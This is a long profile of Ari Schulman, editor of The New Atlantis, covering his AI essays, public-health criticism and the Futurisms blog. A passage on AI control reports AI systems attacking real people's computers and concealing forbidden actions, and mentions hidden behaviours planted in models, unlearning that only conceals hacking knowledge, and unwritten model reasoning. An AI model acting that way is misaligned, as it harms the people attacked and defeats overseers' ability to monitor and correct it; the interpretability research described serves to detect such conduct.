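# Ari N. Schulman: editor of The New Atlantis and critic of technology

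## Who is Ari Schulman, and how did he come to edit The New Atlantis?

Ari N. Schulman is an American writer and the editor of The New Atlantis, a quarterly journal about science, technology and their effects on human life. He has edited it since September 2017. His essays and reporting for general readers mostly concern artificial intelligence and public trust in scientific institutions.

Schulman is a critic of AI who has also studied it and worked in the field. He has a degree in computer science, used neural networks in a web app as a student, and worked on Cyc, an AI project that has run for decades. His February 2009 essay *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* argues against strong AI, which he defines as the thesis that people can program a computer to be intelligent, conscious and emotional. The same year he helped start Futurisms, a blog critical of transhumanism, the view that people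 should use technology to overcome ageing, death, limited intelligence and other human constraints. By 2023 he was telling readers to take the newest AI seriously.

### Training and early work

Schulman has a BS in computer science and a BA in English from the University of Texas at Austin, according to the *Ari Schulman* page of the university's School of Civic Leadership. The page doesn't give graduation dates, but in his 2023 New Atlantis essay *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, he says he studied computer science in the 2000s. He recalls that everything seemed to lead up to the semester when he and his fellow students would qualify for the course called Artificial Intelligence. They knew nobody had built a thinking machine, but they assumed that researchers had found the building blocks and that someone, maybe one of them, would put the pieces together.

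The course disappointed Schulman. As he remembers it, neural networks were the state of the art and had been for twenty or thirty years. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Schulman used neural networks in an app he was building to help students plan their course schedules. They matched the app's list of textbook titles and author names to entries on Amazon, so that he could earn a referral fee when a student bought a book. He grants that a student could not have made money this way without AI research.

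But whenever he adjusted the network to fix one set of false matches, he got three new ones. He saw nothing in it that resembled a grasp of what a book title was, and he could not imagine that more units or more computing power would turn it into something grander. He writes that the more impressed people sounded when he mentioned the technology, the more cynical he felt about it. His cynicism was reasonable for the networks of the day, but his guess about scale now looks wrong, since the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, is itself a very large neural network.

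His job on Cyc exposed him to the opposite approach, symbolic AI, which is built from facts and rules that people write out explicitly. AI research began with this approach in the 1950s, and it dominated the field for about four decades, until statistical methods took over. By the time Schulman arrived, many researchers thought of Cyc as an odd holdover. His title at Cycorp, the Austin company that runs the project, was "ontological engineer". The engineers wrote an ontology, which is a structured, explicit account of what exists in the world and how it fits together.

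Schulman explains how Cyc worked by asking how tall the president was when JFK was born. Google at that time would usually answer 49 feet, because it looked for the most likely association between "tall", "JFK" and "born" and found the elevation of Brookline, Massachusetts, Kennedy's birthplace. Cyc could answer correctly because its engineers had entered general propositions (every human being has a height, every presidency has a beginning and an end) and particular facts about Kennedy and Woodrow Wilson. From these the program could work out that Kennedy was born in 1917, that Wilson was president then, and that Wilson was 5'11". It could also show each step for a person to check.

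Somebody had to enter Cyc's knowledge by hand, and a user then had to translate each question into its logical notation. Schulman cites the company's count of 2,000 person-years spent on the library, of which he contributed what he calls a tiny share. He found the work engrossing and thought the system could do great things. He never felt that it threatened humanity's special place as a reasoning creature, and he says he never heard the project's engineers suggest it would.

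He also worked as a research assistant in the Opinion department of the New York Times. The Gibbons Institute, which hosted him as a speaker, lists both jobs in its biography of him. An older biography at Big Questions Online, *Ari N. Schulman*, lists the Times job but not Cycorp, and credits him with founding two websites, ClassPoint and The Austin Map Project. From its name, ClassPoint could be the course planner, but the biography does not describe it.

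None of these biographies gives dates for Cycorp or the Times. The order matters a little because it affects how much work experience with AI Schulman had when he wrote the 2009 essay. He puts the Cyc job "some years after" his undergraduate education. He also recalls that WolframAlpha, a question-answering site, got the JFK question wrong "at that time", and WolframAlpha did not open to the public until May 2009. If he means the time when he worked at Cycorp, he took the job after publishing the essay, while already on the journal's staff. This inference depends on one phrase, but it is the best evidence available.

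### Rise at the journal

Mastheads and bylines date his career at The New Atlantis more firmly. The months below come mostly from the journal's file names, so some changes may have happened slightly earlier.

- July 2008: Schulman is not yet on the masthead of The New Atlantis (2008). Caitrin Nicol is assistant editor.
- February 2009: he signs *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* as assistant editor, and he still has that title on the masthead of The New Atlantis from January 2011.
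- May 2011: he is a senior editor in The New Atlantis (2011), and remains one in The New Atlantis of November 2012.
- September 2013: he is executive editor in The New Atlantis (2013), second on the masthead after the editor, Adam Keiper. He has the same title in The New Atlantis of July 2014.
- Spring 2015: he signs a long investigation as senior editor again.
- September 5, 2017: the journal announces him as its new editor.

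The announcement, *A Note to Our Readers* (2017), introduced Schulman as someone who had written on philosophy of mind, the Ebola outbreak, and how GPS had changed travel. He had worked at the journal for more than eight years when he succeeded Keiper, who had co-founded it in 2003 and edited it for a decade. Keiper was leaving to become Books & Arts editor of The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, but stayed on The New Atlantis's masthead as a senior editor.

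### The journal and its readers

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a socially conservative group in Washington, founded The New Atlantis in 2003. In 2010 it formed a joint venture with another nonprofit, the Center for the Study of Technology and Society, to publish the journal. The venture ended a few months after Schulman became editor. EPPC announced in *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent* (2018) that the technology center had become sole owner, manager and publisher on January 1, 2018. The center still publishes the journal.

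The journal's name comes from Francis Bacon's 1627 story about an island society with advanced science. In *Our Purpose*, the journal's editors write that they want a culture in which science and technology "work for, not on, human beings". Schulman used a very similar phrase in the 2018 announcement. The editors see dehumanisation as the core worry about technology, and they think public debate relies too much on categories such as privacy, autonomy and corporate misbehaviour. They want wiser limits on some technologies and object to medicine that treats the body as raw material. But they want renewed confidence in the power to invent things that relieve suffering, raise prosperity and open up the universe to exploration.

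The editors call the journal nonpartisan, and its subjects cut across party lines, but it isn't neutral, nor do the editors pretend it is. The stated mission of the Center for the Study of Technology and Society includes promoting American strength and defending American values. Funding comes almost entirely from foundations, individual donors, subscriptions and licensing. The New Atlantis publishes long essays and reports for both lay readers and scholars, and is not an academic journal.

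Schulman gave his fullest account of the journal in *Who Is The New Atlantis For?*, written for its twentieth anniversary in 2023. The journal began during the controversies of the 2000s over human cloning, embryonic stem cells and artificial wombs. Schulman thinks mainstream opinion at the time ranged from complacent faith in progress to something like messianism. William Safire, the New York Times columnist, sent a letter praising the first issue and warning the editors not to let an "anti-Promethean mindset" confine them to one point of view. Schulman thinks this was good advice and that the editors took it. They opposed destroying embryos for research, but they also pressed for alternative sources of stem cells and argued for sending people to Mars.

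When people ask Schulman who reads *The New Atlantis*, he describes contrasting groups. One core group teaches or studies in liberal arts and Great Books programmes, and another comes from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Some readers are socially conservative agrarians who think industry has cut people off from place and family. Others know the journal through *Merchants of Despair*, a book in which the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin defends industrialisation as good for people and nature.

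Schulman sorts these readers into "builders", who are most excited by the gains from technology, and "conservers", who think first of what we might lose. Disputes over a vaccine or a nuclear plant are partly about facts and partly about right and wrong, but he thinks they are also about temperament, since people differ in how much risk they can stand and how much novelty they want. This is why such disputes are hard to settle by argument. It also leads him to doubt that the two camps are stable. He points to liberal cities that went from vaccine scepticism to vaccine passports, and to a political right that dreams both of returning to the fishing village and of high-tech supercities.

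Schulman applies this criticism to his own side too. Many critics of technology argue that modern thinkers such as Bacon and Descartes made a mistake, and that we could recover by undoing it, for instance by reuniting science with the humanities or with virtue. Schulman shares most of their aims, but he objects that they still assume there was an innocent form of technology to rescue, and he doubts there ever was one. He concludes that a consistent suspicion of utopianism, including the kind that tempts anti-utopians, has kept the journal steady.

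In this piece, Schulman is celebrating his own magazine in front of its donors, so he has reason to praise it. He writes that the journal is stronger than ever by any quantifiable measure, but he gives no figures. The piece is more useful as a guide to how he thinks, since he is suspicious of both enthusiasm and dread.

### Writing on scientific authority

Outside his work on AI, Schulman's longest-running subject is how public health agencies lose people's trust. His main work on this is *The Ebola Gamble* (2015), which investigates how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO) handled the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014. He argues that the agencies came to avoid acknowledging risk when they should have avoided the risk itself, and that they cared as much about reassuring the public as about protecting it.

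The argument is about how diseases spread, which the conventional model divides into four routes: direct contact, indirect contact through surfaces, droplets that fall quickly out of the air, and airborne particles that float. Hospitals match their precautions to the route, so the boundary between droplets and airborne particles matters. Schulman found that boundary to be partly arbitrary. CDC guidelines from 2007 put it at about 5 micrometres and gave droplets a range of 3 feet, while other sources said 6 feet or gave no figure. He suggests "projectile" and "mist" as clearer words. Officials who said that Ebola was not "airborne" were using a technical term, but the CDC then published fact sheets making the much broader claim that Ebola does not spread through the air at all.

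Because the CDC ruled out airborne spread, it recommended only surgical masks for the routine care of Ebola patients, not respirators, which filter the air. Its director, Thomas Frieden, had worn a respirator when he visited a treatment centre in Liberia that August. In October 2014 two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient. Their employer said they had followed CDC guidelines. On October 20 the CDC changed its advice and recommended respirators for all Ebola care. A few months later 21 researchers reviewed the literature and judged it very likely that some transmission happens through infectious aerosols.

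The Dallas infections are weaker evidence for Schulman's case than they seem because, as he acknowledges, no definitive investigation had established how the nurses caught the virus. He also accepts that air was not the main route. His criticism of officials' certainty is better supported, since they made flat statements on fragmentary evidence and most of the contrary research had been published before the outbreak. In a shorter follow-up in The New Atlantis (2015), he challenged several of these statements, including the claim that Ebola symptoms always appear within 21 days of exposure. He traces the figure to limited data from the 1970s and cites a later analysis in which between 0.2 and 12 percent of infected people fell ill after that. He also reports there that WHO leaders pressed one of the agency's doctors to take his name off the aerosol review.

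He widened the charge in "Science Anxiety", an essay listed on The Hedgehog Review's page *Ari N. Schulman*, writing of a "long series of instances" in which health agencies met outbreaks with dangerous optimism. In "Dance Till We Die", from summer 2021, he discussed why Covid "security theater" failed, according to The New Atlantis's list of back issues. Security theater usually means measures that look protective but do little to protect anyone, so his complaint seems close to the one about Ebola, that reassurance had replaced protection. That autumn he published "What Is the CDC?", which offers eleven ways of looking at the agency.

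More recently Schulman has written about Jay Bhattacharya, who made similar complaints and then gained the power to act on them as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The New York Times published Schulman's profile of him in September 2025, as the journal's editors noted in *Messages in a Bottle* (2026). Schulman's follow-up in the Winter 2026 issue, *Does MAGA Actually Want American Science to Win?*, deals with two criticisms of the NIH: that it lost the public's trust through groupthink and censorship during the pandemic, and that it turns too little of its research into tangible results. Schulman considers Bhattacharya's vision serious but doubts that he can carry it out. The obstacles are political as well as institutional, and Schulman suspects that the current political climate won't support the open inquiry that science needs.

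Schulman is now also journalist-in-residence at the School of Civic Leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, where he earned his degrees. The school's page, which invites applications for autumn 2027, lists him as the current editor of The New Atlantis.

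## Why did he argue in 2009 that minds are not like computers?

Schulman thought that people who called the mind "software" and the brain "hardware" rarely checked the comparison against real computers. These words have exact meanings in computer science, because engineers built the things they refer to. So in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2009), he explains at length how a computer works before asking whether a mind works the same way. He answers that nobody has shown it does, and that the record of AI research suggests it doesn't. He does not claim to have proved machine intelligence impossible.

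### The bookshelf

If your boss asked you to alphabetize the books on his shelf, you could find the one that comes first and swap it with the book at the left end. Then you could find the first of the remaining books, swap it into second place, and carry on until the shelf is sorted. Programmers call this selection sort. It is an algorithm, which Schulman defines as a set of distinct, well-defined steps leading from a start state (the unsorted shelf) to an end state (the sorted one).

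You could instead use quicksort, where you pick any book, move the books that come before it in the alphabet to its left and those that come after it to its right, and then do the same within each group. For 100 books, selection sort always takes 4,950 comparisons between titles, while quicksort takes about 650 on average. Schulman calls quicksort the fastest known sorting algorithm, which is too strong, since a run of unlucky picks makes it as slow as selection sort.

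Your boss gets the same sorted shelf from both. If he cares only about the result, he is treating you as a black box, a system described only by what goes in and what comes out. Programmers constantly treat code this way, which lets them use it without learning how it works and replace a slow method with a fast one without changing anything that depends on it.

A computer can do things like copy a number from one memory slot to another and check which of two numbers is greater, but it can't follow an instruction like "find the first book". So a programmer has to turn letters into numbers (1 for A, 26 for Z), titles into lists of numbers, and each step of the sort into many smaller steps. The result is a second description of the same job, at a lower level. Schulman calls these levels layers of abstraction, and an ordinary computer has many, from the icons on the screen through programming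 languages and machine code down to logic gates and transistors. You can fully explain what happens at one layer without mentioning the others. "The file opened because I clicked on it" is a correct explanation, and so is a list of what every transistor did.

But a complete description can leave out what you want to know. Schulman imagines that a friend hires you to do a task for his boss and gives you only a list of instructions, each about as simple as checking whether two numbers are equal. You could follow the list perfectly without finding out what the task was. Even if you worked out that you were sorting something, you might never learn whether it was books, names or addresses.

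### What he claimed about minds

Schulman's criticism of the Turing Test comes from the idea of the black box, a system that can be described entirely by its inputs and outputs. In the test, a human judge chats by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Schulman thinks Alan Turing was making the modest point that nobody can observe another being's thoughts directly, so we have to go by signs, and conversation is one of the best. In his view, AI researchers turned this into the doctrine that thinking consists of passing the test. But a program that we can treat as a black box still has something inside it. A teddy bear may comfort a child as well as a person would, but we don't conclude that it loves the child. The test measures a correlate of thinking and does not define it. People still argue about how much good answers reveal about the process that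 produced them, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled".

He also saw a retreat in the history of AI. The first researchers tried to write down the rules of reasoning. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon created Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems by modelling how people solve problems. The organisers of the first AI conference, held at Dartmouth a year later, asserted that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The approach worked well on simple problems, but in the late 1970s researchers realised that it could not recognise objects in a picture, steer a robot around obstacles or make sense of a children's story.

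AI researchers turned to general learning techniques, which find patterns in large amounts of data and have little to do with the particular task. For example, a face-recognition program measured many properties of labelled pictures and used whichever ones predicted a face. Later, some enthusiasts, including transhumanists, hoped to copy the brain neuron by neuron, which might produce a mind without anyone having to understand one. Schulman calls this sequence a regression, in which the target kept moving to a lower layer and hardly anyone remarked that the original goal had been abandoned.

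Copying neurons makes sense only if the mind's layers can be separated as neatly as a computer's. Schulman says that a computer's layers can be separated because engineers designed them that way. We divide nature into physics, chemistry and biology to help us understand it, but nobody can fully explain a chemical reaction without physics. He thinks the brain's layers affect each other in both directions, since chemical imbalances can cause mental disorders and changes in the mind also change the brain. He calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy" and concludes that a copy would need to include every level of the brain that affects thought or is affected by it.

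The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells, a few at a time, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. If copying inputs and outputs weren't enough, he wrote, the person would keep talking normally but gradually stop meaning anything by it, an idea he found astonishing. Schulman agrees that this would be astonishing if neurons are black boxes, but if they are not, he argues, the operation would slowly kill the patient. An engineer copying a chip can ask its designer what it is supposed to do, but nobody designed the neuron, so scientists have to infer what matters about it from observation. Schulman also asks how accurate the copy would have to be, since a processor that got 99.9 percent of its operations right would still make a million errors in every billion.

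### The Chinese Room

Schulman also criticized the philosopher John Searle, a famous opponent of strong AI. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches shapes, follows the instructions and passes back answers that convince them he knows the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a similar program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

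Schulman thinks Searle failed to separate several claims. The first is that following the same formal steps as a person isn't enough for understanding. Schulman finds this hard to dispute, since few people think a graphing calculator understands maths. Searle also claimed that a program could seem to understand without doing so, which fits what Schulman says about the Turing Test. But Searle then claimed that no program could ever think. Schulman calls this a basic logical error, because we can't draw conclusions about all programs from one that only seems to understand. He points out that Searle first used the story against a real program by Roger Schank, which answered basic questions about simple stories. Later versions involved a program able to hold any conversation, which would have to be immensely more complex and did not exist in 2009.

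The usual reply to Searle is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, room and instructions does. Schulman agrees with Searle that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. He also agrees with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Searle does the same when he says it is obvious that the room isn't conscious. Schulman thinks the thought experiment can't settle the matter.

He then concedes a good deal to strong AI. If some program does run the mind, he writes, then the program and our talk of thoughts and feelings are two layers of description of one system. Running the program would be enough to produce the mind, even if nothing in the code mentioned a thought. Whether the mind is a system of that kind remains a factual question. Kurzweil had also predicted machines that might copy the brain's biology without being digital computers. Schulman says we have no proof that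 they are impossible, but he objects that building one would mean abandoning the original project of AI.

Some readers overlooked how much Schulman had left open. In March 2009, the religious magazine First Things recommended his essay as an explanation of why human and computer intelligence differ in kind. The Dish's *Why The Mind Is Not Like A Computer* (2009) more accurately described him as finding a metaphor inadequate.

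### Two replies

The most careful early response appeared in March 2009 on Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind. Its writer doubted Schulman's history of AI, arguing that even the early optimists started with simplified tasks and went wrong mainly by expecting quick progress. The writer also thought that projects such as Blue Brain, which set out to simulate the brain's neurons, showed confidence in faster computers, whereas Schulman thought they showed lost confidence in AI. The writer seems at least partly right. Logic Theorist only proved theorems, so AI research was never quite as grand in practice as the Dartmouth proposal.

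The blogger also thought that Schulman had picked the wrong layers. Schulman looks at a computer as a programmer would, with readable code at the top and transistors at the bottom. For a user, the bottom layer is meaningless symbols, the middle is organised data, and the top is information that makes sense to somebody. AI researchers wanted to reach the user's top layer, and they could do so without finding readable source code for the mind.

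The blogger's best argument compares the mind to a clock. Cogs and springs don't explain what a clock essentially is, but they are all you need to make one, and someone might build a working clock before fully understanding its mechanism. Similarly, a program could sustain a mind even if the mind is not a program. Schulman can accept this, because he never ruled out copying a mind at a low level. But his title is then broader than his argument, which is left as a claim about what we would still not understand after copying a mind.

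Another answer comes from functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. They say a simulation needs only enough fidelity to keep the mind going, even if the layers don't separate perfectly. Schulman anticipated part of this. He quotes Pylyshyn's challenge, "Let Searle name the level", and Kurzweil's view that having to work at a lower level would delay the project by only a decade or two. He replies that we might have to keep going to lower levels, perhaps as far as quantum physics.

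The functionalists have the stronger argument here. Schulman's example of the faulty processor is misleading, because one wrong instruction can crash a program, whereas people go on thinking even though their neurons fire irregularly and some of them die. Schulman himself notes that a mind survives the replacement of the particles in its brain. The layers of a computer aren't fully separate either, since a program that reads one row of a memory chip often enough can flip bits in the next row. Separability is a matter of degree in both brains and computers, so the entanglement he describes makes copying harder but doesn't show that the copy must be exact.

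Still, "enough" has to mean enough for some purpose. If we judge the copy by how it talks and behaves, we are again measuring correlates. The underlying science is also still in dispute. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute cognition at all.

### Does failure count as evidence?

Schulman asks whether we can completely describe the properties of the mind "on their own terms" as an algorithm. He calls this an open empirical question, but says AI's failure to produce such a description suggests the answer is no. The longer the failure lasts, he argues, the more confident we should be in that answer.

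How much it should grow depends on how likely researchers were to succeed if the description existed. Suppose you initially think there is a 50 percent chance that it exists. If fifty years of work had a 90 percent chance of finding it, their failure should lower your estimate to about 9 percent. If the work had only a 20 percent chance, your estimate should still be about 44 percent. Schulman doesn't estimate this chance, but there are reasons to think it was low. Early computers had very little capacity, and a full description of the mind might be far too long for any team to write by hand. The blogger at Conscious Entities made a similar point, remarking that Schulman's objection seemed to be that functionalism "hasn't worked yet".

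In 2009 Schulman wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers despite decades of effort. Language models now handle them easily, so the example is no longer evidence of the limits of computers. But Schulman was using it to criticize a particular method, which was to describe explicitly what understanding a story consists of, and computers didn't gain the ability that way. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks acquired the ability through training. This makes his doubts about explicit description look more justified.

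A trained network is a problem for Schulman's argument because it is also an algorithm by his own definition. It has an input, an output and well-defined steps in between, so at least one procedure can deal with children's stories. He could fairly reply that the steps are multiplications and additions, and that describing a mind on its own terms would mean talking about motives and beliefs. His bookshelf example lays the groundwork for this reply. But the reply narrows his claim to something like "nobody has written a readable program for the mind", which many AI researchers would have granted in 2009.

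The networks also don't fit his history. He had described a retreat that ended with copying the brain, but the breakthrough came from the general learning techniques in the middle. He wrote that few researchers still hoped a single method would produce a thinking machine, and that most were working on small pieces of intelligence they might one day join together. Later, one method, scaled up, learned many of these pieces at once. Schulman discussed this surprise in his 2023 essay for The New Atlantis.

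None of this shows that the networks have minds. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why she thinks AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. Strong AI, as Schulman defined it, also requires consciousness and emotion, and a correct answer about a story is weak evidence of either.

### "No idea how to control it"

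Schulman ends the 2009 essay by warning that if we build AI without understanding intelligence or breaking it into layers and parts, "then we will have no idea how to control it". He adds that we won't be able to shape it, improve it or apply it to anything useful.

The addition was wrong. Companies shape their models by further training and keep releasing better ones, and people use them at work every day. Developers have improved AI much as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics.

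Schulman's warning about control holds up better. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic described researchers as being in almost exactly the position of his hired sorter. They know the arithmetic that each neuron performs but not why it results in the behaviour they see, which makes failures hard to diagnose and safety hard to certify (*Decomposing language models into understandable components*). Control has also failed in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

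Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, and in late 2026 some of them became much more hopeful. Many had given up on studying single neurons because a neuron often responded to things that seemed unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such responses, Anthropic (2023) judged that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that both have in common.

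Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. His colleagues then tested a different open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in most of its neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, which another model could use to distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

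Support also came from outside Cammarata's company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron activates on prompts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on prompts about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron simply promotes the word "John". They also found that models usually spread a fact over many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can still interpret them.

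These results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Schulman's warning, that we could never understand a mind nobody designed. But they don't yet amount to the understanding he had in mind. If the hired sorter learned that certain numbers stood for letters and others for positions on a shelf, he would know far more than before, but he might still not know why his friend's boss wanted the job done. Researchers who can label neurons have made this sort of progress, but they would need to understand more to explain why a model deceived someone.

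Scale is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

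Some of the best-equipped teams have meanwhile stopped making full understanding their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. These teams are betting that partial understanding can give them useful control, a possibility Schulman doesn't consider in his essay.

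There is some evidence for the bet. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to steer open models about as well as specially trained tools could, and to help an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. They also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who checked only the model's answers would have thought it was gone.

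## What did he object to in transhumanism?

Schulman's February 2009 essay dealt with one transhumanist hope, copying a mind into a computer. That autumn he started writing about the rest of the movement on Futurisms, a new blog at The New Atlantis. He thought many of the transhumanists' forecasts were overconfident. His more original objection was that they treat enhancement as a private choice, even though one person's enhancement puts pressure on everybody else.

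### The Futurisms blog

The blog opened in early October 2009 or just before. In his first post for The New Atlantis's blog, dated October 3, Schulman describes his website ClassPoint as a course planning community, so ClassPoint was probably the app in which he had used neural networks.

The other main writer was Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University who was working on a book about the project to remake human beings. The magazine First Things called Rubin and Schulman the blog's founders in *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009). A month later, it listed Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, as a third writer in *The Future of Human Nature* (2009). Guests also contributed, including Mark Gubrud, who wrote *Why Transhumanism Won't Work* (2010). The blog ran until at least March 2014, the date of the latest post in a selection of seventeen published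 by The New Atlantis. The other sixteen are from February 2012 or earlier.

Keiper seems to have written the launch post, since Schulman credits the introduction to "Adam". Writing on behalf of all the editors of The New Atlantis, he promised "civil skepticism" towards several related movements that expected machines to become much more intelligent than people, technology to alter human bodies radically, and minds to merge with machines. The editors suspected that many of the technical forecasts came more from wishes and dreams than from a rigorous look at what is possible. They cared more about the movements' aims, which they thought revealed a "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian" idea of the person and of political community.

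They admitted that this was a fringe that many people considered silly or even crazy, but they thought its hopes were connected to the central aims of modern science, going back to Bacon and Descartes. They also argued that human life could be disrupted if even a few of these wishes came true, and that pursuing them does harm even when they don't. They seem right to have taken the fringe seriously, now that large companies openly aim to build machines more intelligent than people.

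### Watson and the cat brain

IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The commentator Stephen Gordon asked whether the Singularity had just happened, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. A Futurisms post answered that if so, the Singularity was "damned underwhelming". The page shows no byline, but the writer says in the comments that he has studied AI and programmed it professionally, which fits Schulman much better than his co-bloggers.

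Schulman thought the game suited computers, because most clues contain keywords strongly associated with the answer. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of WolframAlpha, had shown that you could get surprisingly far by typing the clues into Google. Schulman argued that to build Watson from there, you would need some language processing to extract possible answers, statistical training to weigh them, and special tricks for the show's jokes and odd categories.

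Schulman looked at clues whose keywords didn't help Watson. One, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. No word in the clue points strongly to Chicago, so a player has to combine several facts about airports and the war. Another clue was about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an Olympic gymnast. Watson answered "leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing one. Schulman concluded that Watson often failed to identify what type of answer a clue required, and that it was nowhere near understanding language.

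A commenter named Driscoll replied that finding a page that contains the answer is much easier than giving the answer. He also relayed IBM's explanation that Watson made the Toronto mistake because *Jeopardy!* categories don't always name the type of answer, so Watson didn't treat them as if they did. IBM said Watson got the question right once "US city" was in the clue itself. Schulman granted that Watson was the finest display yet of existing techniques, but said it was not different in kind from decades-old methods. Driscoll answered that this is true of nearly every invention.

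Schulman was right that Watson didn't truly understand language, and Driscoll agreed. But Driscoll's point about invention has held up better than Schulman's dismissal, since later language models also grew out of long-established statistical methods. Schulman also guessed that joking would be about the last thing AI achieved, but chatbots have been writing passable puns for years.

The blog also covered whole-brain emulation, the proposal to reproduce a mind by copying a brain's structure into a computer simulation. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Anders Sandberg, 2014) divides this into scanning a brain automatically, decoding its circuits, and generating a simulation that matches the original's functions one-to-one. The simulation would also need a body, real or virtual.

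In November 2009 IBM researchers presented a simulation that they said approached a cat's brain in its numbers of neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons. It won them the Gordon Bell prize, an award for supercomputing. Within days the neuroscientist Henry Markram sent an open letter calling their paper a hoax, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) recounts. At the end of December a Futurisms post, *An Ideal Model for WBE (or, I Can Haz Whole-Brain Emulation)* (2009), began with the descriptions then in circulation, which ranged from "cat-scale" to "matching a cat's brainpower". These claims are very different, because a simulation could have as many neurons as a cat and still be unable to do anything a cat does.

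Brain emulation is still a long way off. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a viable emulation would need a wiring diagram, certain cells other than neurons, hormones and similar systems, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use. No existing model has them all. These requirements support Schulman's view that copying neurons alone would leave out too much. But the list is short and its author doesn't think it looks intractable, so it gives little support to Schulman's suspicion that the copying might have to continue down to quantum physics.

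### Enhancement as a private choice

Many transhumanists were libertarians, who wanted the government to leave people free to alter themselves. Rubin had argued on the blog that this position makes sense only if you think no way of life is better than another. In *The Myth of Libertarian Enhancement* (autumn 2009), Schulman worried that most transhumanists would happily accept that premise, so he based his argument on freedom, which they already valued.

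He pointed out that pressure from other people can restrict freedom, just as governments can. When enhancement is common, people who would rather not enhance themselves come under pressure to compete and conform. His examples were doping in professional baseball and the use of Ritalin by students and professionals who had no medical need for it. Each person decides alone, but the decisions affect everyone else. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off.

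Suppose two students compete for a scholarship that is worth 10 points to either of them, and a study pill has side effects as bad as losing 2 points. If neither takes it, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 5 points. If only one takes it, he wins and ends up with 8, while the other gets nothing. If both take it, their chances are even again and each can expect 3. Each student therefore does better by taking the pill, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had taken it.

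Schulman also accused transhumanists of inconsistency. They promise a new phase of human evolution and a remade civilisation, but when asked how society should choose among technologies, they often fall back on personal choice. He concluded that they value individual power more than individual liberty.

A commenter called Chris objected that social pressure isn't force, since a teenager whose friends all smoke is in a different position from one tied down with a cigarette in his mouth. Keiper accepted the distinction but thought the pressure was harsher than it sounded. Transhumanists had often told him that people who didn't want enhancement could live like the Amish. He replied that the Amish way of life came out of painful schisms, and that people who refused enhancement would lose anything like ordinary social and commercial relations with most of humanity. Another commenter, Kurt9, a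 self-described libertarian transhumanist, thought this was an ordinary trade-off, like giving up a career on Wall Street to stay in one's home town.

I think Schulman shows that enhancement is a public question, but not that the public should reject it. He admits that mobile phones created similar pressure, because early adopters gained advantages that led everyone else to buy one. Few people would conclude that somebody should have stopped them. To decide about a particular enhancement, we would have to compare what people gain from it with what they lose because of the pressure, and Schulman doesn't make that comparison in the post.

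### What GPS takes away

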